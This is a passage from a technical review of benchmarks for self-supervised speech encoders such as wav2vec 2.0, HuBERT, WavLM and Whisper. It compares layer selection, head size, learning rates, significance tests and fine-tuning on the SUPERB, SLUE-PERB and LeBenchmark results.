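The choice of layers changes how the encoders rank. On its last layer, wav2vec 2.0 Base ranks fifth of the eight encoders at identifying speakers and sixth at classifying intents, behind APC, an older encoder with 4.1 million weights, on both tasks. On the weighted sum of layers, it ranks second on both, behind HuBERT Base.

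The head also matters here. Using only the last layer multiplies wav2vec 2.0's phoneme error rate by five with a linear head, but its WER by only one and a half with the recurrent head. The last layer evidently still contains the phonetic information, but in a form that a linear head cannot use.

Yang and colleagues trace the problem to how wav2vec 2.0 learns. For each hidden time step, its top layer has to produce a vector that resembles one computed from the early convolutional layers, so its upper layers may go back to representing low-level sound, where phonemes and voices are mixed together. HuBERT predicts group numbers instead, so it isn't tied to the early layers in this way. The effect is extreme in wav2vec 2.0 Large, where a linear head on layer 23 of 24 had a phoneme error rate of 93.23% and identified 0.35% of speakers.

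### Single layers and voice conversion

Yang and colleagues also trained heads on one layer at a time, using every second layer to save computing. Low layers tended to be best for speech enhancement, middle layers for speaker and emotion tasks, and high layers for phoneme recognition. Within the middle layers, emotion tended to peak higher than speakers. In HuBERT Large, speaker identification accuracy peaked at 87.84% in layer 9. Layer 23 had the lowest phoneme error rate, 3.92%, but its speaker identification accuracy was only 63.63%. The weighted sum of layers beat the best single layer on both tasks, with 90.33% speaker identification accuracy and a 3.54% phoneme error rate.

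A single layer sometimes scored higher than the weighted sum of layers. Speaker identification accuracy was 83.81% with layer 5 of HuBERT Base, against 81.42% with the weighted sum, and emotion recognition accuracy was 66.58% with layer 13 of wav2vec 2.0 Large, against 65.64%. A weighted sum can put all its weight on one layer, so with ideal training it would do at least as well as any single layer on the training data. The comparison also slightly favours single layers, because it takes the best of six or twelve test scores. Yang and colleagues kept the weighted sum as the default because the gains from single layers varied between encoders and the weighted sum needs only one training run.

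The exception was voice conversion, which turns a recording of one person into the same sentence in another person's voice. The head is a speech synthesiser trained on 60 recordings of the target speaker. During training, the encoder's vectors carry the same voice that the head must produce, so layers rich in speaker information help. During testing, the vectors carry a different speaker's voice, and some of it can leak into the output. The layer weights cannot adapt to this mismatch because it does not occur in training.

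The main measure is mel-cepstral distortion (MCD), which measures how far the sound spectrum of the converted speech is from a reference recording. Lower is better. The developers also run a speech recogniser on the output and report its WER. The table compares the weighted sum with the single layer that has the lowest distortion:

| Encoder | MCD, weighted sum | MCD, best layer | WER, weighted sum | WER, same layer |
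|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Large | 7.22 | 7.06 (layer 23) | 9.00% | 11.43% |
| WavLM Large | 7.30 | 7.06 (layer 23) | 9.95% | 10.85% |
| data2vec Large | 7.02 | 6.75 (layer 21) | 8.80% | 14.50% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 7.63 | 7.50 (layer 23) | 15.80% | 42.55% |

Yang and colleagues recommend single layers for this task because the distortion (MCD) fell for every encoder. They treat MCD as the primary metric because it follows human judgements more closely than WER does. But WER rose for every encoder, and the layer chosen as best for wav2vec 2.0 Large is the nearly useless one described above.

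The evidence for leakage is indirect. A speaker verification system already accepted at least 97% of the weighted-sum conversions as the target speaker, and using single layers changed that figure by no more than 1.25 points. The pattern across layers is better evidence. In data2vec Large, the layer with the lowest distortion has a phoneme error rate of 2.58% and a speaker identification accuracy of only 7.38%, so it encodes the words with little information about the voice.

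This also explains why the voice conversion ranking differs from the others. With the weighted sum, CoBERT Base, a relative of HuBERT and data2vec, and the two data2vec encoders rank highest. All three identify speakers less well than HuBERT and WavLM encoders of the same size.

### Layer weights as evidence

Training sets the layer weights separately for each task, so many researchers have used them to infer where an encoder stores each kind of information. If the weight for speaker identification is highest at layer 6, for example, they conclude that layer 6 holds the most speaker information. Yang and colleagues tested this inference and found it unreliable.

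One problem is that layers' values differ in scale, so a layer's weight can misrepresent its influence. Suppose the values in layer A are around 10 and those in layer B around 0.1. If A has a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 0.9, A contributes about 1 to the sum and B about 0.09, so B has nine times the weight but less than a tenth of the influence. In the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the last layer's values are very small and its weight is very large, even though the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 Large contains almost nothing useful.

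To remove this effect, Yang and colleagues used what they call normalised benchmarking. Before the weighted sum, they rescale each vector h:

ĥ = (h − m) / s

where m is the mean of the numbers in that vector and s is their standard deviation. All layers then have the same scale, and the training proceeds as usual. The change hardly affected the task scores. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the new weights and the scores that the layers earned alone.

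| Task | Correlation between layer weights and single-layer scores |
|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition | 0.39 |
| Speaker identification | 0.49 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.37 |
| Voice conversion | −0.69 |
| Speech enhancement | 0.71 |

The weights are a fair guide only for enhancement. In voice conversion they correlate negatively with layer performance, as expected if training gives more weight to layers that carry the speaker's voice. For the other three tasks, the correlations are positive and statistically significant (p-values between 0.007 and 0.041) but too weak to identify the best layer. In HuBERT Large, speaker information rises smoothly to layer 9 and then declines, yet the three highest weights for speaker identification are on layers 3, 6 and 12, with little on layers 7 to 11.

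The normalisation removed differences in scale, so they cannot be the reason here. A likely reason is that neighbouring layers hold much the same information. Layers 7, 9 and 11 of HuBERT Large all identify speakers with between 86.8% and 87.9% accuracy. Many different sets of weights would therefore give nearly the same score, and training finds only one of them. A layer can also get a high weight by adding information that the others lack, even if it does poorly alone.

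The layer weights work better for smaller encoders. In the 36-encoder manuscript, the correlation for phonemes and speakers was 0.7 for Base encoders and 0.32 for Large ones. Yang and colleagues advise testing each layer separately, which requires one training run per layer.

Researchers have still drawn conclusions from the layer weights. In *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024) studied MR-HuBERT, a variant of HuBERT whose middle layers work in 40-millisecond steps and have their own training objective. They concluded, partly from the layer weights, that the extra objective makes the middle layers more useful for recognising words. This conclusion is probably sound, because they tested Base encoders, where the weights are more reliable, and a separate measure that needs no head also showed more word information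 in those layers.

The inference is weaker in Baroudi, Bredin and colleagues (2025), *On the Use of Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Speaker Diarization and Separation*, although the paper cites the 2024 study. In their diarization tests, encoders trained on audiobooks had their highest weights on layers 1 to 3. A version of WavLM trained on conversations had its highest weights on layers 7 to 10 and made fewer errors. They suggest that using higher layers contributed to the better result. They describe no normalisation and no single-layer tests, so differences in scale between the two kinds of checkpoint could explain part of the shift in weights.

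### Learning rates

The head's learning rate can reverse the order of HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base, and it can also distort the comparison between two sizes of one encoder. At the software's default rate of 0.0001, HuBERT Base scores 67.37% on speaker identification and HuBERT Large scores 86.94%, a gap of almost 20 points. At each encoder's best rate, they score 81.42% and 90.33%, a gap of about nine points.

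No other fixed learning rate would solve this. The best rate for HuBERT Base, 0.1, made training break down for HuBERT Large and for both wav2vec 2.0 encoders. The effect of the learning rate also depends on the task. For intent classification, each of the four encoders scores within about two points at the two rates that Yang and colleagues list.

Small score differences in papers that use the default learning rate are therefore weak evidence that one encoder is better than another. Clark and colleagues trained all their heads at the default, and their encoders' intent accuracies range from 98.1% to 98.6%. Changing the learning rate shifted HuBERT Base's accuracy on that task by half a point, as much as that whole range.

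### Which gaps are statistically significant

Even with well-tuned heads, one encoder can outscore another because the test set happens to suit it. Yang and colleagues checked this for the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, data2vec and WavLM. All four are tested on the same recordings, so a paired test can compare them recording by recording.

For the tasks scored by accuracy, they used the McNemar test. It ignores the recordings that both systems get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number that only system A gets right and c the number that only system B gets right. If the systems were equally good, b and c would differ only by chance. The test computes

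χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and such a difference is usually called significant. Whether a lead is significant depends on how consistent it is. Suppose A gets nine more recordings right than B. If b is 60 and c is 51, χ² is 81/111, or 0.7, and the lead could easily be luck. If b is 10 and c is 1, χ² is 81/11, or 7.4, and luck is an unlikely explanation.

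The other tasks needed other tests, such as a t-test for diarization and a test of proportions for speaker verification. With six pairs of encoders on each of 15 tasks, there are 90 comparisons, and 13 of them were not significant. Five of those were in speaker verification and diarization. The table gives the p-value for each pair without WavLM, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two encoders were equally good:

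| Pair of Large encoders | Verification, EERs | p | Diarization, error rates | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 | 5.99% and 5.65% | 0.039 | 5.75% and 5.62% | 0.157 |
| HuBERT and data2vec | 5.99% and 5.73% | 0.121 | 5.75% and 5.53% | 0.051 |
| wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec | 5.65% and 5.73% | 0.604 | 5.62% and 5.53% | 0.541 |

WavLM Large is clearly ahead of the other three models, with error rates of 3.77% on verification and 3.24% on diarization. The order of the other three on diarization is not meaningful, and on verification only HuBERT's last place has any support. Of the remaining eight gaps, two are in word recognition (HuBERT against wav2vec 2.0, and data2vec against WavLM), and there is one each in phoneme recognition, keyword spotting, query by example, intent, emotion and out-of-domain recognition.

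The size of a gap between two models' scores does not reliably show whether the gap is statistically significant. In query by example, a gap of 1.22 points between wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec was significant, while a gap of 1.53 points between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT was not. In speech enhancement, PESQ scores ranged only from 2.52 to 2.70, but every difference was significant because it recurred across the test recordings.

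Whether a difference counts as significant also depends on the test. For word recognition, the published study used a test designed for speech recognisers, which compares errors segment by segment, and found no significant difference in two of the six pairs. The 36-encoder manuscript used a t-test on whole recordings and found no significant difference in four.

These tests account for chance in the choice of test recordings, but not in the training of the head. The 2024 paper lists two speaker identification scores for data2vec Large, 79.24% and 76.77%, apparently from separate runs. The gap is about 204 of the 8,251 test recordings. Since b + c, the number of recordings that only one run got right, cannot exceed 8,251, χ² would be at least 204²/8,251, or 5.0. The difference would therefore be significant under the McNemar test even though both runs use the same encoder. A significant result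 shows that one trained system beats another, but not necessarily that its encoder is better.

The tests also do not show whether a ranking holds on other data. Baroudi and colleagues object that SUPERB builds its diarization recordings from LibriSpeech, which many encoders were also pre-trained on. They tested frozen Base encoders on DIHARD 3, a set of real recordings from varied settings, with a more modern diarization system. On SUPERB's data, WavLM Base had the lowest error rate at 4.83%, followed by HuBERT Base at 5.88% and wav2vec 2.0 Base at 6.08%. On DIHARD 3, WavLM had the highest at 20.9%, compared with 20.3% for HuBERT and 20.4% for wav2vec 2.0. These gaps are small and Baroudi and colleagues report no significance test, but WavLM no longer had a clear lead.

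### Scarce, noisy and reverberant data

Yang and colleagues then changed the labelled data for three tasks and checked whether the four Large encoders still ranked in the same order. For phoneme recognition, they cut the training speech from 100 hours to one hour and then to ten minutes. For speaker identification and emotion recognition, they kept 30 recordings per speaker or emotion, and then five. In a second set of tests, they used all the labelled data but added background noise, room echo, or both.

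The four encoders kept the same order on speaker identification and emotion recognition. The order was easy to preserve on speaker identification because the encoders started far apart, at roughly 95%, 90%, 86% and 77%. MiniSUPERB's test with 1% of the training data included encoders with closer scores, and some pairs did switch order.

In phoneme recognition with 100 hours of clean speech, HuBERT Large and WavLM Large were statistically tied, with error rates of 3.29% and 3.22%. HuBERT Large did better with only an hour or ten minutes of speech, while WavLM Large did better with noise or echo. data2vec Large, the best on clean speech, lost the least from having fewer labels, but WavLM Large overtook it when the recordings had both noise and echo. WavLM's training with noise and second voices probably helped. Models that tie on SUPERB's standard test can therefore still differ in ways that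 matter to someone with little data or noisy recordings.

In the noise tests, Yang and colleagues added noise to both the training and test recordings, so each head could learn to handle it. The results do not show how well a head trained on clean speech would work in a noisy room, which is a common situation in practice.

Small training sets spread the scores apart, so Yang and colleagues see them as a way to make SUPERB harder. Small sets would also make training faster, and the team planned to use them to try fine-tuning and several heads per task.

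### Enhancement and separation

The encoders did worst on enhancement and separation, where the output is cleaned-up audio. Fourteen of the 33 scored below filterbanks on at least one of these tasks, and none came close to the best specialised systems. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the leading encoders' coarse 20-millisecond steps.

The evidence comes from Huang, Watanabe and colleagues (2022), who designed SUPERB's heads for these two tasks in *Investigating self-supervised learning for speech enhancement and separation*. The head receives the encoder's vectors and predicts a mask, which sets how much of each frequency to keep at each moment. Applying the mask to the spectrogram of the noisy or mixed recording gives the cleaned voice. Huang and colleagues made HuBERT produce a vector every 10 milliseconds by halving the step size of its last convolutional layer. The table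 shows how much the separated voice improved over the mixture, in decibels. Ten decibels is a tenfold improvement in the ratio of the wanted voice to everything else.

| Input to the head | 20 ms steps | 10 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spectrogram | 8.79 dB | 9.89 dB |
| HuBERT Base | 9.36 dB | 10.47 dB |
| HuBERT Large | 10.45 dB | 11.26 dB |

HuBERT Base beats the spectrogram by about 0.6 decibels when both use the same time step, whether 10 or 20 milliseconds. In the standard comparison, HuBERT uses 20-millisecond steps and the spectrogram uses 10-millisecond steps, and HuBERT Base loses by 0.5 decibels. SUPERB's filterbanks also use 10-millisecond steps, so part of the encoders' poor showing comes from this mismatch.

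Time resolution also explains much of the performance gap with specialised systems. Huang and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet, a separation network that works directly on the waveform, with different step sizes. It gained 14.34 decibels with steps of half a millisecond but only 9.64 with steps of 10 milliseconds, less than either HuBERT encoder gained at that resolution.

A second cause is that the encoders discard detail. A head on the lowest layer of HuBERT Large gained 9.96 decibels, compared with 8.58 on layer 12 and 5.75 on the last layer. Learning to predict hidden speech from its context rewards a network for keeping the broad pattern of an utterance, but rebuilding a voice requires the fine structure of the sound. Training data also matter. Most of the encoders had learned only from clean audiobooks, and several that did well on clean mixtures lost their advantage when the mixtures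 contained noise.

Baroudi and colleagues found a way around the resolution problem. They left the separation network's own fine-grained input in place and added the frozen encoder's vectors to it, repeating each vector to fill the gaps. They tried this with three separation networks, of which SepFormer is the strongest. The figures are again improvements in decibels, on a different dataset and with a slightly different measure:

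| Separation network | No encoder | wav2vec 2.0 Base | HuBERT Base | WavLM Base | w2v-BERT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-TasNet | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| DPRNN | 18.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| SepFormer | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 21.5 |

Every encoder improved the results of the two weaker networks. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT made SepFormer's result slightly worse, and WavLM improved it by only half a decibel. The largest gain came from w2v-BERT 2.0, which has 581 million weights and was trained on 4.5 million hours of audio. Baroudi and colleagues suggest that much of what the smaller encoders supply is redundant for a network as strong as SepFormer.

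## SLUE-PERB (2024): small head, large head and fine-tuning on the same models

The 2021 fine-tuning benchmark took most of its frozen scores from another group, and the 2024 check of SUPERB's protocol left out fine-tuning. In *On the Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for Spoken Language Understanding*, Arora, Pasad and colleagues (2024) ran both frozen and fine-tuning tests themselves. They tested encoders frozen with a small head, frozen with a large head, and fine-tuned with the small head. Their benchmark, SLUE-PERB, uses the same encoders, datasets and software in all three setups, which makes it easier to tell what caused a change in score.

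### Tasks, encoders and setups

The tasks require more understanding than SUPERB's short commands. *SLUE Phase-2* (Shon, Arora and colleagues, 2023) added four tasks to an earlier set that covered sentiment and named entities.

| Task | Recordings | Training speech | Output | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | YouTube conversations (VoxCeleb) | 12.8 hours | Positive, negative or neutral | Macro F1 |
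| Named entities | European Parliament speeches (VoxPopuli) | 14.5 hours | Names, dates and amounts, with their types | F1 |
| Entity localisation | The same speeches | None of its own | Start and end time of each entity | Frame F1 |
| Dialogue acts | Scripted calls to a bank | 6.8 hours | One or more of 18 functions, such as statement or question | Macro F1 |
| Question answering | Spoken questions and read articles | 244 hours | Start and end time of the answer | Frame F1 |
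| Summarisation | TED talks | 664 hours | Title and abstract | ROUGE-L, BERTScore |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Frame F1 measures how well the predicted stretch of time overlaps the true one. ROUGE-L measures a summary's word overlap with a reference summary, and BERTScore uses a language model's vectors to measure how similar the two are in meaning. Arora and colleagues also report WER on the VoxCeleb and VoxPopuli recordings.

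The comparisons below cover five large encoders. Three are the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. The other two come from supervised models, which learned from transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio paired with text, and OWSM 3.1, an open reproduction of Whisper, was trained on 180,000 hours of public data. Arora and colleagues used only the encoders of these two models, without the decoders that write the text. They tested Whisper medium, whose encoder has 316 million weights, about as many as WavLM Large. OWSM's encoder has 561 million. The comparisons leave out a sixth encoder, with about 83 million weights and at most 260 hours of task-specific training data, which came last on most tasks.

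In every setup, the head receives a weighted sum of the encoder's layers. For sentiment and dialogue acts, the small head averages its input over time and applies a linear layer. For the other tasks, it is a two-layer Conformer (four layers for question answering) trained with CTC. The large head has a 12-layer Conformer encoder and a 6-layer Transformer decoder, which generates the answer one token at a time. Arora and colleagues added the large head because of the 2023 evidence that changing the head changes how encoders rank. They didn't fine-tune any encoder with it.

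### Dialogue acts

Fine-tuning changed the ranking most on dialogue acts. The table shows macro F1 on the test set, in percent:

| Encoder | Frozen, small head | Frozen, large head | Fine-tuned, small head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWSM 3.1 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 72.1 |
| Whisper medium | 59.7 | 67.8 | 69.8 |
| WavLM Large | 54.6 | 67.4 | 71.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 51.2 | 65.8 | 71.3 |
| HuBERT Large | 48.0 | 66.1 | 72.7 |

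With the small frozen head, HuBERT ranks last, 18 points behind OWSM. After fine-tuning it ranks first, and the five encoders are within three points of each other. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.3. A developer who used the frozen test to choose an encoder for fine-tuning would have picked OWSM and scored only 0.6 points below HuBERT. However, it would have been wrong to conclude from the frozen test that HuBERT was unsuitable for the task.

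After fine-tuning, HuBERT ranks first on the test set but fourth on the development set, where the order is OWSM (76.8), WavLM (75.9), wav2vec 2.0 (75.3), HuBERT (73.8) and Whisper (72.5). The frozen order is the same on both sets, and its correlation with the fine-tuned order is +0.4 on the development set. Because macro F1 averages over 18 classes, HuBERT's 0.6-point test lead over OWSM could come from an 11-point difference on a single dialogue act. On both sets, though, fine-tuning removes most of the gap between the encoders.

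The low frozen scores may also be partly due to how the small head was set up. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, trained a linear head on a weighted sum of the layers of the smaller HuBERT Base for the same task. With the encoder frozen, the model scored 66.3 on the test set, 18 points above HuBERT Large in SLUE-PERB. Fine-tuning raised the score to 69.9, a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 24.7 in SLUE-PERB.

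The cause of this difference is unclear, since both studies searched over learning rates. It may be SLUE-PERB's rule that an act is reported only if its probability is above 50%. Under this rule, a head scores zero on a rare act if it never assigns the act a probability above 50%, even if the probability is higher in the right places.

### Where fine-tuning lowers the score

Compared with the small frozen head, fine-tuning improved 20 of the 21 scores of the three self-supervised encoders. It improved four of OWSM's seven scores and only two of Whisper's. Whisper and WavLM make a useful comparison, because their frozen scores on transcription and entities were close:

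| Measure | Whisper, frozen | Whisper, fine-tuned | WavLM, frozen | WavLM, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, VoxCeleb (WER) | 15.0 | 20.5 | 14.1 | 12.1 |
| Words, VoxPopuli (WER) | 12.5 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| Named entities (F1) | 63.1 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| Entity localisation (frame F1) | 71.8 | 56.6 | 72.0 | 71.7 |
| Sentiment (macro F1) | 49.6 | 51.8 | 43.3 | 47.9 |

The three VoxPopuli rows come from one trained system, so they are not independent evidence. The system outputs a transcript with markers around the entities. The WER is computed on the transcript without the markers, and the time steps at which the system outputs an entity give its location. Whisper's four losses therefore come from two systems, one for each dataset.

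Localisation fell by 15 points while named-entity F1 fell by only three. CTC may explain part of this. It ignores timing, so fine-tuning can shift symbols away from the moments when the words occur. The evaluation corrects for a constant shift but not an irregular one.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the supervised encoders did badly because fine-tuning trained too many weights, especially in OWSM. That can't be the whole reason, since Whisper's encoder is the same size as WavLM's and lost far more than OWSM's. The search for good settings wasn't small either, covering learning rates from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ and several warm-up lengths and training durations. Pasad concludes that a good fine-tuned checkpoint can be hard to reach with less than 20 hours of labelled speech. Whisper's higher error rates therefore reflect a failure of training, not a limit of the encoder. The fine-tuning recipe matters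 enough that *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (2026) compares eight of them.

### The large head against fine-tuning

The table lists the best score in each setup and counts how many of the five encoders did better with the large frozen head than with fine-tuning:

| Task and measure | Frozen, small head | Frozen, large head | Fine-tuned | Large head better than fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
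| Sentiment, macro F1 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 51.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Named entities, F1 | 64.5 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Entity localisation, frame F1 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 5 of 5 |
| Words, VoxCeleb, WER | 14.1 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 2 of 5 |
| Words, VoxPopuli, WER | 10.4 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 2 of 5 |
| Dialogue acts, macro F1 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Question answering, frame F1 | 17.4 | 22.5 | Not run | |
| Summarisation, ROUGE-L | No usable output | 16.5 | Not run | |

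The large head does best on named entities, where WavLM scores 5.2 points higher with it than with the small head and 3.4 points higher than with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does best on dialogue acts for every encoder, although the large head for this task has at least 114 million weights, about three and a half times as many as for the other tasks. For the three self-supervised encoders, fine-tuning also gives the lower WER in five of six comparisons.

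On sentiment, the large head was trained to write the label followed by the full transcript, so it learned from human transcripts as well as labels. The small head was trained only on the labels, whether the encoder was frozen or fine-tuned. The large head raised HuBERT's score from 41.0 to 52.2, compared with 46.5 for fine-tuning, but some of that gain may come from the transcripts rather than the head's size.

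The small head could not summarise, because CTC assigns each output symbol to a point in the recording and keeps the symbols in order. This works for a transcript, but a summary may use words the speaker never said and follow a different order. Arora and colleagues found that they needed a decoder to get coherent text. Their large head first learned to transcribe TED talks and then to summarise them from the first 30 seconds of audio.

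The five encoders have similar summarisation scores, with ROUGE-L from 16.0 to 16.5 and BERTScore from 83.0 to 83.8. Whisper ties for last on ROUGE-L but comes first on BERTScore. Even the small task-specific encoder reached 15.4 and 82.9, so this test provides little evidence about which frozen encoder is best.

In question answering, a frozen score can depend on the length of the input. The small head scored 17.4 with WavLM and 0.1 with Whisper, and the large head raised Whisper only to 1.6. Whisper was trained on 30-second clips, whereas the articles alone last nearly 40 seconds. Arora and colleagues extended the signals that mark positions in the recording to two minutes, but this didn't solve the problem. OWSM was also trained on 30-second clips, yet it scored 14.0 with the small head and 20.3 with the large head, so clip length alone doesn't explain Whisper's result.

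Fine-tuned scores depend on the head too. In earlier work that Pasad describes, wav2vec 2.0 Large fine-tuned with a linear head scored an F1 of 50.9 on the same named-entity test. In SLUE-PERB, it reached 62.9 with a two-layer Conformer head. The training recipes also differed, so the head may not account for all 12 points. Adding a 4-gram language model to the earlier system raised its F1 to 64.8 with the encoder unchanged.

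### Supervised against self-supervised encoders

Arora and colleagues conclude that supervised encoders do best at classification, while self-supervised ones match or beat them at tasks that output sequences or times. The results with a small head on a frozen encoder clearly support the claim about classification, since Whisper and OWSM beat all three self-supervised encoders on both sentiment and dialogue acts.

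The other half depends on WavLM. With the same head, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 did worse than both supervised encoders, Whisper and OWSM, on named entities, localisation and both WERs. After fine-tuning, they did better than both on all four measures. Supervised training probably makes words easier for a small head to extract, and this advantage disappears once the other encoders are also trained on transcripts. Whisper's poor fine-tuning runs also contributed to the reversal, but OWSM's WER on VoxCeleb improved with fine-tuning and was still higher than HuBERT's and wav2vec 2.0's.

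WavLM led on named entities, localisation and both WERs in all three setups. Its pre-training data included 24,000 hours from VoxPopuli, the collection of parliamentary speech used for the entity tasks, and Pasad suspects that this helped. WavLM also had the lowest WER on VoxCeleb, so training on parliamentary speech cannot be the only reason for its lead.

Arora and colleagues still describe supervised encoders as better at classification with the large head, but the sentiment scores don't support this. Wav2vec 2.0 comes first with 53.3, OWSM has 52.8, and Whisper, which led with the small head, is last with 51.0. The five models are within 2.3 points of each other, compared with nine for the small head.

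The next table shows how well the small frozen head's ranking of the five encoders predicts the other two rankings, as Spearman correlations calculated from the published test scores:

| Task | With the large frozen head's ranking | With the fine-tuned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Words, VoxCeleb | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Words, VoxPopuli | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Named entities (F1) | 0.8 | 0.0 |
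| Entity localisation | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dialogue acts | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Question answering | 0.9 | Not run |

The encoders mostly kept their ranking when the small head was replaced with the large one, but not when they were fine-tuned. Sentiment is the exception in both columns. Each value is uncertain because there are only five encoders, and the three VoxPopuli rows share their systems. Even so, outside sentiment, the small frozen head was a poor guide to which of these encoders would be best after fine-tuning.

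In newer work that uses a language model as the head, which encoder does better also depends on the task. In *SLAM-LLM* (2026), WavLM Large gave better speech recognition than Whisper's medium and large encoders. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026), frozen Whisper did better than HuBERT and WavLM at answering spoken questions. The paper's explanation is that training on transcripts brings Whisper's vectors closer to the meaning of text.

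### Cost, practical advice and gaps

Arora and colleagues recommend the frozen encoder with the large head when answers don't have to come quickly. For most tasks the large head has 32 to 35 million weights to train, compared with more than 300 million when fine-tuning one of the Large encoders. The large head slows the finished system by a factor of more than 2.5 on every task. If speed matters, they recommend fine-tuning with the small head, which takes more computation during training but leaves the finished system as fast as a frozen encoder with the small head.

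There appear to be some exceptions in the paper's own scores. For dialogue acts, fine-tuning is more accurate and faster to run. For Whisper on transcription and entities, a frozen encoder with the small head is more accurate than fine-tuning and just as fast.

SLUE-PERB's advice lacks fine-tuning evidence for question answering and summarisation, because fine-tuning on 244 and 664 hours of speech exceeded the group's computing budget. Fine-tuning was most likely to help on these two datasets, the largest in the study. The study therefore compares fine-tuning with frozen encoders only where labelled speech is scarce, with 15 hours or less per dataset.

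The paper gives a single score for each system, without repeated runs, error bars or significance tests. The study used the ESPnet toolkit, whose published configuration for WavLM with the large head on sentiment lists one random seed. The final weights average the ten best checkpoints, which smooths fluctuations within a training run but doesn't show how much a second run would differ. Gaps of a point or less, such as the one between HuBERT and OWSM on dialogue acts, are too small to rank encoders.

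SLUE-PERB also leaves out adapters, which its developers name as future work. Pasad later tried LoRA on HuBERT Base with a linear head:

| HuBERT Base, test set | Dialogue acts, macro F1 | SLURP scenario, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 66.3 | 62.7% |
| LoRA in all 12 layers | 67.9 | 78.5% |
| LoRA in four layers | 69.5 | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.9 | 88.4% |

On dialogue acts, LoRA in four layers came within half a point of fine-tuning while training about 110,000 weights, head included, instead of 90 million. Finding those four layers meant searching all 793 combinations of up to four layers, which cancels much of the saving. On SLURP, with 85 hours of labelled speech, LoRA closed only about 60% of the gap between the frozen and fine-tuned encoders.

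## French and multilingual benchmarks that added fine-tuning and adapters

SLUE-PERB included fine-tuning from the start. Two older benchmark families, LeBenchmark and ML-SUPERB, used frozen encoders for most of their tasks and added fine-tuning later. LeBenchmark covers French, and ML-SUPERB applies SUPERB's design to more than 140 languages. Both now include frozen and fine-tuned scores for the same encoders, and ML-SUPERB also covers adapters, LoRA and partial fine-tuning.

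### The French encoders of LeBenchmark 2.0

In *LeBenchmark 2.0*, Parcollet, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) objected that SUPERB keeps every encoder frozen, while most practical systems train the encoder together with the head. The first LeBenchmark had tested emotion recognition and speech translation with frozen encoders only, and version 2.0 added fine-tuning for both. It also dropped the frozen test for word recognition, because that test had always given worse results.

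The benchmark includes ten French encoders, all wav2vec 2.0 models. They differ in size, from 26 million weights ("light") to 965 million ("xlarge"), and in the amount of French speech used for pre-training. Each encoder's name includes both, so 7K-large is a Large encoder trained on about 7,700 hours. The smallest collection is 1,096 hours of audiobooks. The larger ones add radio broadcasts and European Parliament speeches, and the 14,000-hour collection also adds about 6,600 hours of audiobooks read by volunteers. For comparison, Parcollet and colleagues also tested two multilingual models based on wav2vec 2.0, XLSR-53 (53 languages) and the xlarge version of XLS-R (128 languages).

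### Emotion recognition, frozen and fine-tuned

The emotion task that allows a paired comparison uses THERADIA, a set of recordings of 61 older people doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant. It is small, with about six hours of speech and 1,110 training clips. Annotators rated how strongly each clip expressed emotions such as "relaxed", "frustrated" and "anxious". The head, a linear layer whose outputs are averaged over time, predicts ten such ratings. The score is the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the predictions match the ratings exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Parcollet and colleagues averaged it over the ten emotions.

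| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1K-base | 0.151 | 0.246 |
| 1K-large | 0.001 | 0.319 |
| 2.7K-base | 0.083 | 0.013 |
| 3K-base | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 3K-large | 0.002 | 0.224 |
| 7K-base | 0.106 | 0.000 |
| 7K-large | 0.000 | 0.230 |
| 14K-light | 0.241 | 0.283 |
| 14K-large | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| 14K-xlarge | 0.237 | 0.226 |
| XLSR-53 Large | 0.004 | 0.232 |
| XLS-R xlarge | 0.072 | 0.205 |

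Fine-tuning improved eight of the twelve encoders. The best encoder after fine-tuning, 1K-large, had scored almost zero when frozen, and the Spearman correlation between frozen and fine-tuned scores is −0.03. Parcollet and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a frozen ranking to choose an encoder for fine-tuning.

Much of the disagreement comes from failed runs. Four Large encoders scored close to zero when frozen, well below the 0.075 of filterbanks. Parcollet and colleagues don't know why, but their choice of layer probably contributed. They gave the head only the second-to-last layer, layer 23 in a Large encoder, for every frozen task except speaker verification. Yang and colleagues had found that a linear head could extract almost nothing from layer 23 of the English wav2vec 2.0 Large. In speaker verification, where the head received a weighted sum of all layers, the frozen 3K-large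 and 7K-large did about as well as the Base encoders.

The head or its training must matter too, because 7K-large had the best frozen score on translation, using the same layer with a Transformer head.

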